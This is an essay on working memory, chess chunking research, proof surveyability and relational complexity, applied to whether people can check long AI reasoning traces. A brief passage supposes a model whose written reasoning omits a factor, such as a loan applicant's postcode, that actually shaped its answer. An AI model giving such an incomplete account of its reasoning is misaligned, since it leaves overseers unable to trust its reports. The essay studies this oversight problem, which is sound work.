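# Chunking, long context windows and whether people can still check AI reasoning

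## Working memory, context windows and what checking means

People use working memory to hold and manipulate information during a task, and most psychologists put its capacity at a handful of items. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can take hundreds of thousands of words into account at once, and they often write out long reasoning before they answer. People read that reasoning to catch mistakes and to decide whether to trust the answer. Given the difference in memory, it is unclear whether they can still check the reasoning step by step, as a mathematician checks a proof.

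An argument short enough to check by hand illustrates what checking involves. The claim is that if p is a prime number greater than 3, then p² − 1 is a multiple of 24. (For p = 7, p² − 1 is 48.) The third column below lists each step's premises, which are the earlier statements it depends on. The last column lists every earlier statement that a reader without the page would need to remember at that point, because either that step or a later one uses it.

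| Step | Statement | Premises | Earlier statements to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p is a prime number greater than 3 | given | none |
| 2 | p is odd | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | p is not a multiple of 3 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1) | none (algebra) | 2, 3 |
| 5 | p − 1 and p + 1 are neighbouring even numbers | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3 | none | 3, 4, 6 |
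| 8 | p − 1 or p + 1 is a multiple of 3 | 3, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 9 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 24 | 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 10 | p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 | 4, 9 | 4, 9 |

No step has more than two premises. The memory load peaks at step 8, where the reader uses statements 3 and 7 and has to keep 4 and 6 for later. With the page in view, the reader needs only the two statements the step uses and can look both up. Step 6 also relies on a fact that the table leaves out, which is that one of any two neighbouring even numbers is a multiple of 4. A reader who doesn't know this will get stuck there, however good their memory.

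### How much a person can hold

Psychologists use "short-term memory" and "working memory" for much the same thing. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a limited store whose contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. The name "working memory" caught on after Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch stressed that people also manipulate what they hold, for instance when they reason.

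The best-known estimate of working memory's size is seven items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two quite different kinds of experiment that both gave roughly that number. In one, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of several tones it was. They could reliably distinguish about six pitches. In the other, people heard a list at one item per second and repeated it back.

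Miller had expected memory for lists to have a fixed capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. If people can recall seven decimal digits, which carry about 23 bits, they should manage only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, at about 10 bits each. They managed about five. The theory also predicts 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but people managed about nine. Miller concluded that the number of chunks stays roughly constant, a chunk being a group of items that long-term memory treats as one familiar unit. Someone who repeats five short words has recalled five chunks, even though the words contain some fifteen speech sounds. Later experiments have shown how far practice can enlarge each chunk.

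The lower estimate, about four, comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) collected experiments in which people could neither rehearse the items nor combine them into bigger chunks, in some cases because they had to repeat a single word over and over while the items appeared. On average, they remembered three to five chunks. The other estimate, about seven, is higher because it measures how much an adult can repeat back with the help of rehearsal and grouping.

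Miller seems to have partly known this. In *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, Cowan (2015) published emails in which Miller recalled that by 1954 one version of the memory task was already giving a limit of about four items. Miller suspected that people usually reached seven by combining the first items, which they had rehearsed, with a lingering echo of the last few, but he was "stuck with 7" because of the results on tones.

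Cowan's four-chunk estimate excludes tasks in which the material stays in view, because a person can then clear working memory and refill it by looking again. A written argument stays in view, so the four-chunk limit restricts how many premises a single step can draw on at once, but not how long an argument a person can check. Cowan also excluded tasks in which people must store intermediate results while holding the items. An example is comparing each new item in a stream with the one three places back, which people find hard. Judging an inference is a task of this kind, so the practical limit is probably a little below four premises per step.

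Researchers still dispute the figure. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes continuing disagreement over how to define and measure the limited resource, and Cowan lists seven rival positions, one of which holds that the limit depends on elapsed time rather than the number of items. Another question is what people lose when working memory is full. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a word chosen at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused words from the same list and rarely chose a word from outside it. They remembered which words they had heard but lost track of where each one went. If the same happens with arguments, an overloaded reader will tend to remember a condition but attach it to the wrong quantity, which is harder to notice than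 forgetting the condition entirely.

### Context windows and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. A window of 400,000 tokens holds about 300,000 words. Everything the model works from has to fit in the window, including the user's instructions, any attached documents and whatever the model has written so far. Much of what it has written may be its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token joins the window and can influence all later ones, so the model can use the trace roughly as a person uses scratch paper for long division.

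People often call the context window the model's working memory, and the comparison is fair up to a point. Both determine what is available for the next step. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless someone puts it back in. The model also has a much larger and more permanent store in its weights, the numbers set in training, much as a person has long-term memory.

The comparison also fails in other ways. Text in the window stays there word for word instead of fading after 20 seconds. Each token takes up one place, however common the phrase around it, so knowledge doesn't help a model fit more into the window, as chunking helps people hold more in memory. In these respects the window is more like the page on a reader's desk than the reader's mind. Four chunks and 400,000 tokens are therefore a poor comparison, because the second figure includes the text in front of the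 model while the first leaves out the text in front of the person. A large window is also weak evidence of how many premises a model can combine in a single step, and long-context tests have to measure separately how much of the window a model uses.

### Local and global checks

A reader who has approved all ten steps of the argument about primes has made ten local checks, each a judgement that one step follows from its premises. Suppose the author now presents the same ten steps as proof that if p² − 1 is a multiple of 24, then p is prime. Every step is still sound, but the conclusion is false, because 25² − 1 is 624, or 26 × 24, and 25 is not prime. To catch this, the reader needs a global check, a judgement that the whole argument establishes the conclusion its author claims.

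Philosophers drew a similar distinction in a debate about computer-assisted proof. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977, with John Koch's help on the computing. They assumed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one configuration from a long list, and that any configuration on the list would allow a smaller map that also needs five colours, which is a contradiction. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) reports that the list had about 2,000 configurations, later reduced to 1,482, and that the computers ran for more than 1,200 hours, doing work that nobody could do by hand.

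Two years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accept this result have changed what they mean by "proof". Secco and Pereira (2017) set out the reasoning in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. A traditional proof is convincing, can be put into a formal language, and is surveyable, which means roughly that a person can go through it and verify it. The four colour proof is not surveyable, because no one could verify the calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians rely on the computer instead, and they trust it from experience, as they would trust a laboratory instrument, so on this view part of the proof is an experiment.

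Tymoczko compared accepting a computer proof to trusting Simon, a Martian genius whose colleagues accept any theorem he announces because of his high reputation. Lamberov answers that people build computers and can explain how they work, so a computer proof is not like a prophecy. This answer is weaker for language models, because their developers did not write the procedures the models follow.

Other philosophers thought Tymoczko had overstated the novelty. Paul Teller replied that he had confused a proof with its verification. Teller argued that a complicated argument may still be a perfectly good proof even if one reader cannot follow it, and that a worry about hidden errors is a worry about whether the proof is correct. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience, but thought that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. In a recollection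 that Secco and Pereira cite, Appel described an early audience in which the people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, adds that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. If surveyability requires one person to verify everything, much of ordinary mathematics lacks it too.

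Part of the trouble was that the word "survey" was ambiguous. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes used it to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it step by step. In *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, Bassler (2006) proposed separating local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow how each step leads to the next, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp how the steps together prove the theorem. Descartes had advised readers of a long deduction to run through it repeatedly, until they could pass from the first step to the last with almost no help from memory. Lamberov judges the four colour proof globally surveyable but locally unsurveyable, because mathematicians understand its plan and how its large parts connect but cannot trace every step.

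Understanding the plan is still less than a global check. A mathematician can know how the list of configurations is supposed to work without knowing that the list is complete. Similarly, someone who reads a good summary of a long reasoning trace can understand its plan without knowing that the trace carries it out correctly. Someone who instead spot-checks twenty steps may find them all sound but still not know whether the steps together support the answer.

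### Four versions of the worry

Some writers on AI expect the gap in capacity to put machine reasoning completely beyond human understanding. Kaj Sotala discussed larger memory in 2017 as one advantage an AI could have over humans. Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that advanced systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people could not understand some of the explanations they did get. In the strongest version of this worry, a system takes a step that depends on fifty premises at once. No familiar pattern groups the premises, so no person can judge the step, however long they look at it.

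People who say that AI reasoning is becoming impossible to check may be worried about memory, but they may also mean that the checker lacks time, expertise, or any assurance that the text shows how the model reached its answer. These problems call for different remedies.

The worry about memory is overstated for deductive arguments. Logicians have standard systems of rules in which every inference uses one or two premises, and in principle a mathematician can rewrite any ordinary proof in such a system. A step with fifty premises becomes many small steps, and the reader can write down the intermediate results, though some may themselves be unwieldy. Reasoning that weighs evidence isn't guaranteed to divide this way. If a diagnosis depends on fifty signs that matter only in combination, a doctor who inspects them three at a time may never see why together they favour one disease over another.

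Rewriting a proof in small steps takes time. A person could follow each step of the four colour calculation, but there were too many steps to check. More hours or more people help with that problem, but not with a single step that contains too much to hold in mind.

Checking an argument separately requires expertise, because written arguments leave things out. Lamberov retells a story from the mathematician Brian Davies, in which a student at a lecture began to doubt a generalised form of Mercer's theorem. Nobody had published a proof, which the student took for a hole in the argument, but specialists in the field could see at once how to produce one and regarded the omission as routine.

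Finally, a reader may want to know how the model reached its answer. A model could try p = 5, 7, 11 and 13, guess the pattern, and only then write the ten steps about primes. This hardly matters for a theorem, because anyone who checks the steps learns that the result is true. But suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and the reader wants to know whether the applicant's postcode played a part. The written argument may be sound at every step and never mention the postcode, whether or not it played a part. Even unlimited memory and time would not help the reader find out.

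## How chunking lets experts remember more

Most of the evidence on how experts get round the limit of a few chunks comes from chess, where federations rate players on a fine scale and researchers can count exactly how many pieces someone remembers. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how players choose their moves. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but a large difference in memory. He showed players a position from a master game they didn't know, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, while the weakest player, who was still strong by club standards, placed barely 50%.

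### The five-second test

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it with no time limit. On positions from the middle of a game, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage evidently came from recognising patterns in real positions rather than from a better memory in general.

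The master did less well than de Groot's masters, who had placed nearly every piece. The master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. The master recognised the game in four of the nine but remembered those only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so the chunks that helped were probably smaller than a whole game.

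Chase and Simon needed to know where one chunk ended and the next began. They filmed the same players copying a position onto a second board while the original stayed in view. The players glanced at the original, put down a few pieces and glanced back. Chase and Simon assumed that each glance took in one chunk. Pauses between pieces from the same glance seldom exceeded two seconds, while pauses that included a new glance averaged about three. Players could not look back during the memory test, so Chase and Simon used the pauses instead, treating any longer than two seconds as a boundary between chunks.

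They checked this rule by noting, for each pair of pieces a player put down in succession, whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they were on neighbouring squares, and whether they had the same colour or type. Two pieces picked at random from these boards have none of these relations 32% of the time. The figure was 26% for pairs placed on either side of a long pause, and 3% for pairs placed within two seconds of each other. Pieces placed in a quick burst were therefore nearly always related, while pieces separated by a long pause were not much more related than a random pair.

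Most of the master's chunks were ordinary patterns. Of the 77 with at least two pieces, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of one colour. The master's first chunk on a board averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Chase and Simon had expected everyone to recall the same number of chunks, but the master recalled nearly eight per board and the beginner about five. They suggested that the master might be grouping chunks into larger units, or working out where some of the remaining pieces should be.

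### Chunking theory step by step

Chase and Simon's explanation became known as chunking theory. In chess, a chunk can be a common pattern such as White's castled king, with the king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. According to the theory, players learn chunks slowly, needing about eight seconds of attention to store a new one in long-term memory and a second or two to add a piece to an existing one.

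Recognition is much faster. When the player next sees that corner of a board, a series of tests on what is visible (is there a pawn on f2? is there one on g2?) leads to the stored pattern. Psychologists call the branching set of tests a discrimination net. Each test takes about a hundredth of a second, and the player isn't aware of any of them.

Working memory then holds only a pointer, a label the player uses to find the pattern again, so the five pieces take up one place. To rebuild the board, the player uses the pointer to recall the pieces in quick succession, then pauses before moving to the next pointer. A beginner has no stored pattern for that corner and may need a separate place for each piece. Five seconds is too short to learn even one new chunk, so what a player recalls depends almost entirely on patterns learned beforehand.

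The theory also explains de Groot's finding that masters don't search more than weaker players. Chunks have moves attached to them, so recognising a pattern brings a plausible move to mind. The player imagines making it, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and continues from there.

### Fifty thousand chunks

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program called MAPP that simulated part of this process. Using its stored patterns, it remembered boards better than strong club players but worse than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results to estimate that a top player has between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later writers often gave the figure as 50,000, roughly the number of words an educated adult knows. Simon and Chase thought that learning so many would take at least ten years.

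The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number of chunks was far too high. If a chunk records only how the pieces relate to one another, the same chunk can represent a pattern in either White or Black, and the same pattern shifted by a few squares. On that assumption, Holding estimated the number at about 2,500.

Gobet and Simon tested the assumption that chunks ignore location in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (1996). They showed 25 players some positions as they had occurred and others flipped left to right, top to bottom with the colours exchanged, or both. Flipping preserves every attack and defence, so under this assumption it should not affect recall. But recall fell by about 10 percentage points when the board was flipped left to right. Masters dropped from 77% to 63%.

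Gobet and Simon ran the same test on a simplified version of CHREST, a program that learns chunks from grandmaster games and stores each one with its exact squares. The program lost about 11 points. Pertti Saariluoma had reached a similar conclusion by dividing boards into quarters. Players remembered a board assembled from quarters of four different games about as well as a real position, as long as each quarter stayed in its original corner. When he swapped two quarters of a single position, players remembered the moved pieces badly.

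These results remove most of Holding's reason for a smaller number, but they don't establish how many chunks experts store. Flipping positions top to bottom had almost no effect on the players' recall. It lowered the program's recall by only two points, even though the program stores White and Black versions of a pattern separately, so we can't tell from this test whether people store both. The program's recall also rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. A small error in measuring recall therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks, which makes "tens of thousands" a safer estimate than 50,000.

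### Too many boards

According to the original chunking theory, a player holds everything seen in five seconds in working memory, where a distraction should erase it. The psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position reduced recall only a little.

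Chunking theory has more trouble explaining how players recall several boards. In *Templates in chess memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon showed players up to five positions in a row for five seconds each. The percentage they recalled fell with each extra board, but strong players still remembered more pieces than the theory allowed. One master trained until he could rebuild nine boards with better than 70% accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. Seven chunks of five pieces would be only 35. He used a mnemonic that linked boards to the names of famous players, but that doesn't explain where he stored the contents of nine boards. Simon had helped create chunking theory, but in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000) he and Gobet accepted that parts of the original model were wrong.

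Larger chunks would solve the problem by letting a player remember just one per board, but the player would need to know an enormous number of them because a particular arrangement of 15 pieces seldom recurs exactly.

Gobet and Simon proposed the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. The core holds about a dozen pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a familiar type of position, such as one arising from the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, a chess opening. The slots hold what varies, which may be a single piece, a smaller chunk or a plan. A master who glances at a board recognises a few chunks, which lead to the template. The master can then fill a slot in about a second, because the place for the information already exists. This lets the master remember the whole board by its template, with much of the detail already in long-term memory, where a distraction does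 less damage.

Templates don't make learning any faster. Gobet and Simon guessed that each one takes hours to build, and that masters have several thousand while club players have few. The full version of CHREST includes templates, and its simulations of the several-board experiment fit the results well. Using a template is supposed to leave it active for a while in long-term memory, which would help explain why distraction does so little harm, but the program did not yet simulate this when Gobet described it in 1998.

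### S.F. and long-term working memory

A different account of fast storage grew out of an experiment that Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). The subject, a student known as S.F., had an ordinary memory and could at first repeat back about seven random digits, heard at one per second. After practising for more than 230 hours over about a year and a half, he could repeat 79.

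S.F., a keen runner, remembered groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he might turn it into an age or a date. This chunking can't fully explain how he remembered 79 digits, because they make about 20 groups, far more than working memory holds. S.F. also arranged the groups into larger groups, in an order he had settled beforehand. To recall the digits, he went through the arrangement place by place, and each place reminded him of the group he had attached to it. Ericsson and Chase called such an arrangement a retrieval structure.

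The skill applied only to digits. When the experimenters switched to consonants, S.F. could repeat about six. His working memory had not grown, and the groups he made stayed at three or four digits.

Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended the idea in *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995). They argued that experts in many fields, including medicine and mental arithmetic, learn to store information in long-term memory quickly and reliably, with cues that bring it back when they need it. An expert could then draw on much more than the few items in working memory. For chess, they suggested the retrieval structure might be a mental board with a place for each of the 64 squares.

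Ericsson and William Oliver earlier found some direct support for a mental board. They had one strong player memorise a 40-move game and then named squares at random. The player took about two seconds to say what stood on each square and was right more than 95% of the time. Gobet replies that a player could do this with templates too. Testing the player on random boards might have decided between the two explanations, but nobody did this.

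Templates and retrieval structures both let an expert put new information into places prepared in advance. A retrieval structure such as a mental board with 64 squares would work for any position, whereas a template only becomes available once the player has recognised a familiar type of position.

### Tests that separate the theories

The table lists each theory's predictions for four measurements. The predictions for long-term working memory are based on an assumed mental board with a place for every square.

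| Measurement | Chunking theory | Template theory | Long-term working memory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's advantage on random boards | small | small | large | small |
| Loss of recall after a distracting task | large | small | small | 6 to 8% |
| Chunks recalled from one board | about 7 | about 3 | no figure | about 2 to 5 |
| Master's largest chunk | 4 or 5 pieces | sometimes 15 or more | no figure | about 15 on a screen, 7 or 8 with real pieces |

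Chess experts remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do, though for two decades textbooks reported that experts lose their whole advantage on them, as Chase and Simon's master had. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest group had beaten the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 600 times. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had three players. Most of the other experiments were also too small to detect the effect on their own. Players with an extra 400 rating points, about the gap between a strong club player and a master, recalled roughly one more piece on random boards and five more on real ones.

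Chunking theory should have predicted masters' small advantage at remembering random boards. Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will sometimes recognize one that appears by chance, and in simulations, a program with more chunks also remembers random boards slightly better. Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain the advantage, because masters put no more pieces in the wrong place than weaker players did in the studies that counted these errors.

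Masters place only five or six pieces correctly after seeing a random board for five seconds, and about 17 out of 26 after a full minute. A mental board with 64 places should help them remember many more. Gobet also argues that a player would have to store one piece every 0.16 seconds to memorize a full board of 32 in five seconds, while the other memory experts in Ericsson's research needed at least a second per item.

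Although Gobet argues against the theory, he also considers a more favourable version, in which players file whole patterns in the retrieval structure instead of single pieces. This version fits most of the results, but only by assuming that storage is fairly slow when the board is unfamiliar. That assumption fits poorly with Ericsson and Kintsch's emphasis on speed, and it leaves pattern recognition to explain most of the results. The case against long-term working memory is therefore strong for the 64-square board and much weaker for the general idea. S.F. is still a good example of the general idea, because he deliberately trained his memory on items that arrived in a fixed order.

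Chunking theory and template theory predict different numbers of chunks. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson tested four masters, four club players and four novices on both real boards and a computer screen. They counted only groups of two or more pieces as chunks, because single pieces were often guesses. On the screen, all three groups recalled fewer than three chunks on average, and the masters' largest chunks averaged about 15 pieces. On real boards, masters and club players recalled between four and five chunks, and the masters' largest chunks were half the size. The number of pieces recalled correctly was the same on the screen and on real boards.

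Gobet and Clarkson attribute the difference to players being able to pick up only four or five pieces at once. Reaching for more causes a pause, which makes one large chunk look like two. This would also explain why Chase and Simon had found such small chunks. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit perfectly, since the masters' largest chunks on real boards averaged 7.5 pieces, more than a hand can hold. The low count on screens isn't entirely secure either, because Gobet and Simon had counted about four chunks per board for masters in their mirror-image experiment, which also used a screen and excluded single pieces. The evidence is against seven, but it doesn't establish whether the number is two, three or Cowan's four.

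All these counts depend on the two-second rule. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) tried a method that ignores timing. They showed each position several times and counted pieces as a chunk if the person recalled them consecutively on two separate attempts. In one case, this method counted six pieces as one chunk, while the two-second rule split them into three because the player had hesitated twice.

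Gong and colleagues compared 25 rated chess players with 25 people who couldn't say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. The groups of pieces these non-players recalled can't come from years of chess, so some of what researchers count as chunks may be visible arrangements, such as a row of pawns. The players still differed from the non-players on nearly every measure, and among the players, the largest chunk grew with rating. The size of the largest chunk is therefore better evidence of expertise than the number of chunks.

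### What an expert brings to an unfamiliar argument

People who check arguments for a living presumably rely on chunks too. A mathematician may take in a standard construction as one unit, while a student has to keep each condition in mind separately. If these chunks work like those in chess, they have three limits.

Chunks take a long time to learn. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions. Their chunks grew measurably over fifteen sessions, but masters have practised for years. Chunks also help only in the domain where they were learned. S.F.'s skill with digits didn't help him remember letters, and when Soviet psychologists gave leading chess masters a set of mental tests in the 1920s, the masters did better than other people only on the tests that involved chess. Chunks depend on familiar structure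 too, as the results with random boards show.

We can only infer that memory helps an expert less with an unfamiliar argument than with a familiar one of the same length. A random board is too extreme a comparison, because a sound argument has structure even when it is new to the reader. In a closer comparison, Saariluoma read out the moves of chess games, one every two seconds, to players who had no board in front of them. Some games were real, some consisted of random but legal moves, and some broke the rules.

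After 15 moves, masters could locate nearly all the pieces in both real games and random legal ones, but fewer than 20% of them when the moves were illegal. By move 25, their recall was still close to 90% for real games but had fallen to 60% for random legal ones. Each random legal move was easy to follow, but together the moves led to positions unlike any the masters had studied. A specialist could similarly lose track of a language model's long argument if every step obeys the rules but the steps combine in an unfamiliar way.

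The inference may not hold, because the chess experiments measure recall, while a person checking an argument can look back at the page. Experts also have knowledge that doesn't depend on having seen a particular pattern. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes research in which players who understood more chess concepts remembered positions better than others with the same amount of experience. A reader who understands the concepts in an argument may therefore follow unfamiliar reasoning better than the chess experiments suggest.

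Presenting information in groups can also help people remember it. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) describes an experiment in which Peter Frey and Peter Adesman showed players a chess position a few pieces at a time, in groups that belonged together. The players remembered more of the position than when they saw the whole board at once for the same 12 seconds.

An experiment could test whether chunks matter for checking proofs as they do for recall. Researchers would write two versions of several proofs, one by a standard route and one by an unfamiliar route, with the same number of steps and premises per step and comparable planted errors. Specialists in the field and mathematicians from other fields would look for the errors with the page in front of them. If chunks do matter for checking, the specialists' lead in errors found per hour should shrink on the unfamiliar versions.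 If the lead stays the same, specialists must be relying on something else when they check.

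## How people check proofs and programs

A reader with the page in view can look up any earlier statement, but still has to combine the parts of a step mentally. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argued in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that the difficulty depends on how many variables a person must relate at once, which they called relational complexity, rather than on how many items the person is storing.

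Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, it relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the diner also spends more on important occasions, but mostly when they have plenty of money, the relation has three variables. Hunger may add a fourth, since a hungry diner is tempted to overspend unless they are really poor. Each variable changes the effect of the others, so the diner can't consider them one at a time.

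What counts is the hardest moment in a task, and a long task can be easy throughout, like counting the peas in a box. A short one can be very hard. Halford and colleagues give the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Remembering nine words is no great trouble, and here they are on the page, but the reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at the same time. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

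Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that adults can relate about four variables at once. They called this a soft limit because most of the experiments gave a range of values. They also offered a reason for the limit, based on simulated neural networks. If a network represents each variable by n numbers, a relation between k variables takes about n^(k+1) units, where the extra 1 is for the name of the relation. With n = 10, two variables need 1,000 units, four need 100,000 and five need a million. The brain may not represent relations this way, and the calculation better explains why there should be a limit than why it should be four.

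The same count applies to the steps of an argument. Halford and colleagues treat "John is taller than Mary, and Mary is taller than Sue, so John is taller than Sue" as a relation between three things, the two premises and the conclusion. A limit of four would then allow three premises and a conclusion, which fits the earlier estimate of slightly fewer than four premises per step. But the number of premises is only a rough guide, because a single premise can be hard by itself. For example, the equation a/b = c/d relates four numbers, which may be why children find proportions difficult.

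### Graphs with too many variables

To test the limit, psychologists need a problem that people can't break into easier parts. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions. Suppose fertiliser raises a crop's yield more on watered fields than on dry ones. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of fertiliser depends on water. If the size of that difference also depends on the soil, it is a three-way interaction, and nobody can describe it correctly without considering the soil.

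Thirty academics who were used to interpreting such data saw bar graphs about invented variables and had to fill the gaps in a description so that it matched the graphs. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were of each answer. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the study, explains that the researchers used unfamiliar problems so that people could not rely on chunks they already knew.

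The academics were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford quotes a participant as saying of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The participants had the graphs in front of them, so being able to look at the information on a page does not remove the limit on how much a person can process in a single step.

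The exact number is less certain than it looks. The 2005 study's figure of four variables counts only the influences, such as fertiliser, water and soil. In 1998 Halford's group also counted the outcome, so they treated a four-way interaction as a relation between five variables. They asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten answered two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way. Heath and Hayes (1998) questioned whether the experiments that Halford's group relied on were representative.

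Problems with four variables can also be easy. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 220 students comparisons such as B < G and G > K and asked them to order the letters without taking notes. With no time limit, the students averaged 9.66 out of 10 on three-letter problems and 9.52 on four-letter problems. They could presumably place one letter at a time, which doesn't work for interactions.

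Halford's theory accommodates this result too easily. It defines a task's load by the least demanding method people have for it, so when a problem with four variables proves easy, a defender can always reply that people found a way to relate fewer. The theory makes a firm prediction only once someone has established which method people use.

### Taking a step in parts

Halford and colleagues argue that people cope with complex ideas by breaking the task into parts and working through them in sequence, or by treating several variables as one chunk.

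People can work through a problem one part at a time once they know where to divide it, but finding the division can be the hard part. Halford and colleagues borrow a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Counting back five days from Friday makes the day before yesterday a Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the effort goes into working out the order of the steps. A writer can spare the reader that effort by writing out the steps of an argument.

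Some relations lose information when people divide them, but others do not. Halford and colleagues give three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Someone could split these into two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game took place. Combining the lists gives back exactly the original facts.

If Mark also played soccer at the school, the lists show that John played soccer and that soccer took place at both the park and the school. Combining them produces the false conclusion that John played soccer at the school. A checker who verified each list separately would approve both and still be wrong about John, so the person, the game and the place now have to be kept together.

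People may not notice when they have oversimplified a problem. Halford and colleagues compare an overloaded person to a researcher who runs an experiment with three interacting factors but analyses them only two at a time. Most of the researcher's conclusions will be correct, but they will miss anything that depends on all three factors. Someone who simplifies a step of a proof or program in this way could honestly report that it is sound after checking only an easier version of it.

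### What a chunk can hide

Chunking also limits how a person can use a concept. Speed is distance divided by time, so it relates three variables, but a driver can read it as a single number on a dial. Halford and colleagues argue that while someone treats speed as one unit, they can't use the relation between distance and time inside it. To work out what happens if the distance grows and the time shrinks, they have to unpack the chunk and deal with all three variables again. But a person can build on the chunk. Acceleration is a change in speed over time, and force is mass times acceleration, so a physics student can reach complicated ideas without relating more than four things at once.

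The following short argument contains an error that the chunk makes easy to miss.

1. A town is 60 km away.
2. A driver goes there at 60 km/h and comes back at 30 km/h.
3. The average speed for the round trip is therefore 45 km/h.
4. The round trip is 120 km, so the driving takes 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Step 3 looks fine to anyone who treats the speeds as plain numbers, because 45 is halfway between 60 and 30. Step 4 follows correctly from step 3. But the journey out takes one hour and the journey back takes two, so the driving takes three hours and the average speed is 40 km/h. To see that the driver spends twice as long at the lower speed, the reader has to unpack each speed into a distance and a time.

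To find this mistake, the reader needs a reason to unpack the chunk, but no extra knowledge and very little memory. Experts can unpack their chunks too, but they use chunks to avoid unpacking everything, and a faulty step may look the same as a sound one until they unpack it.

Experts can also miss something because a familiar pattern holds their attention. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked strong chess players to find the quickest win in a position. A smothered mate, a well-known manoeuvre in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces, took five moves, while a less familiar line took three. All the players quickly spotted the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter.

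Those who didn't find the shorter win then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this altered version. The percentages below, from *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* by the same three psychologists, show how many players found the three-move win.

| Players, strongest first | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate ruled out |
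|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
| Class C | – | 0% |

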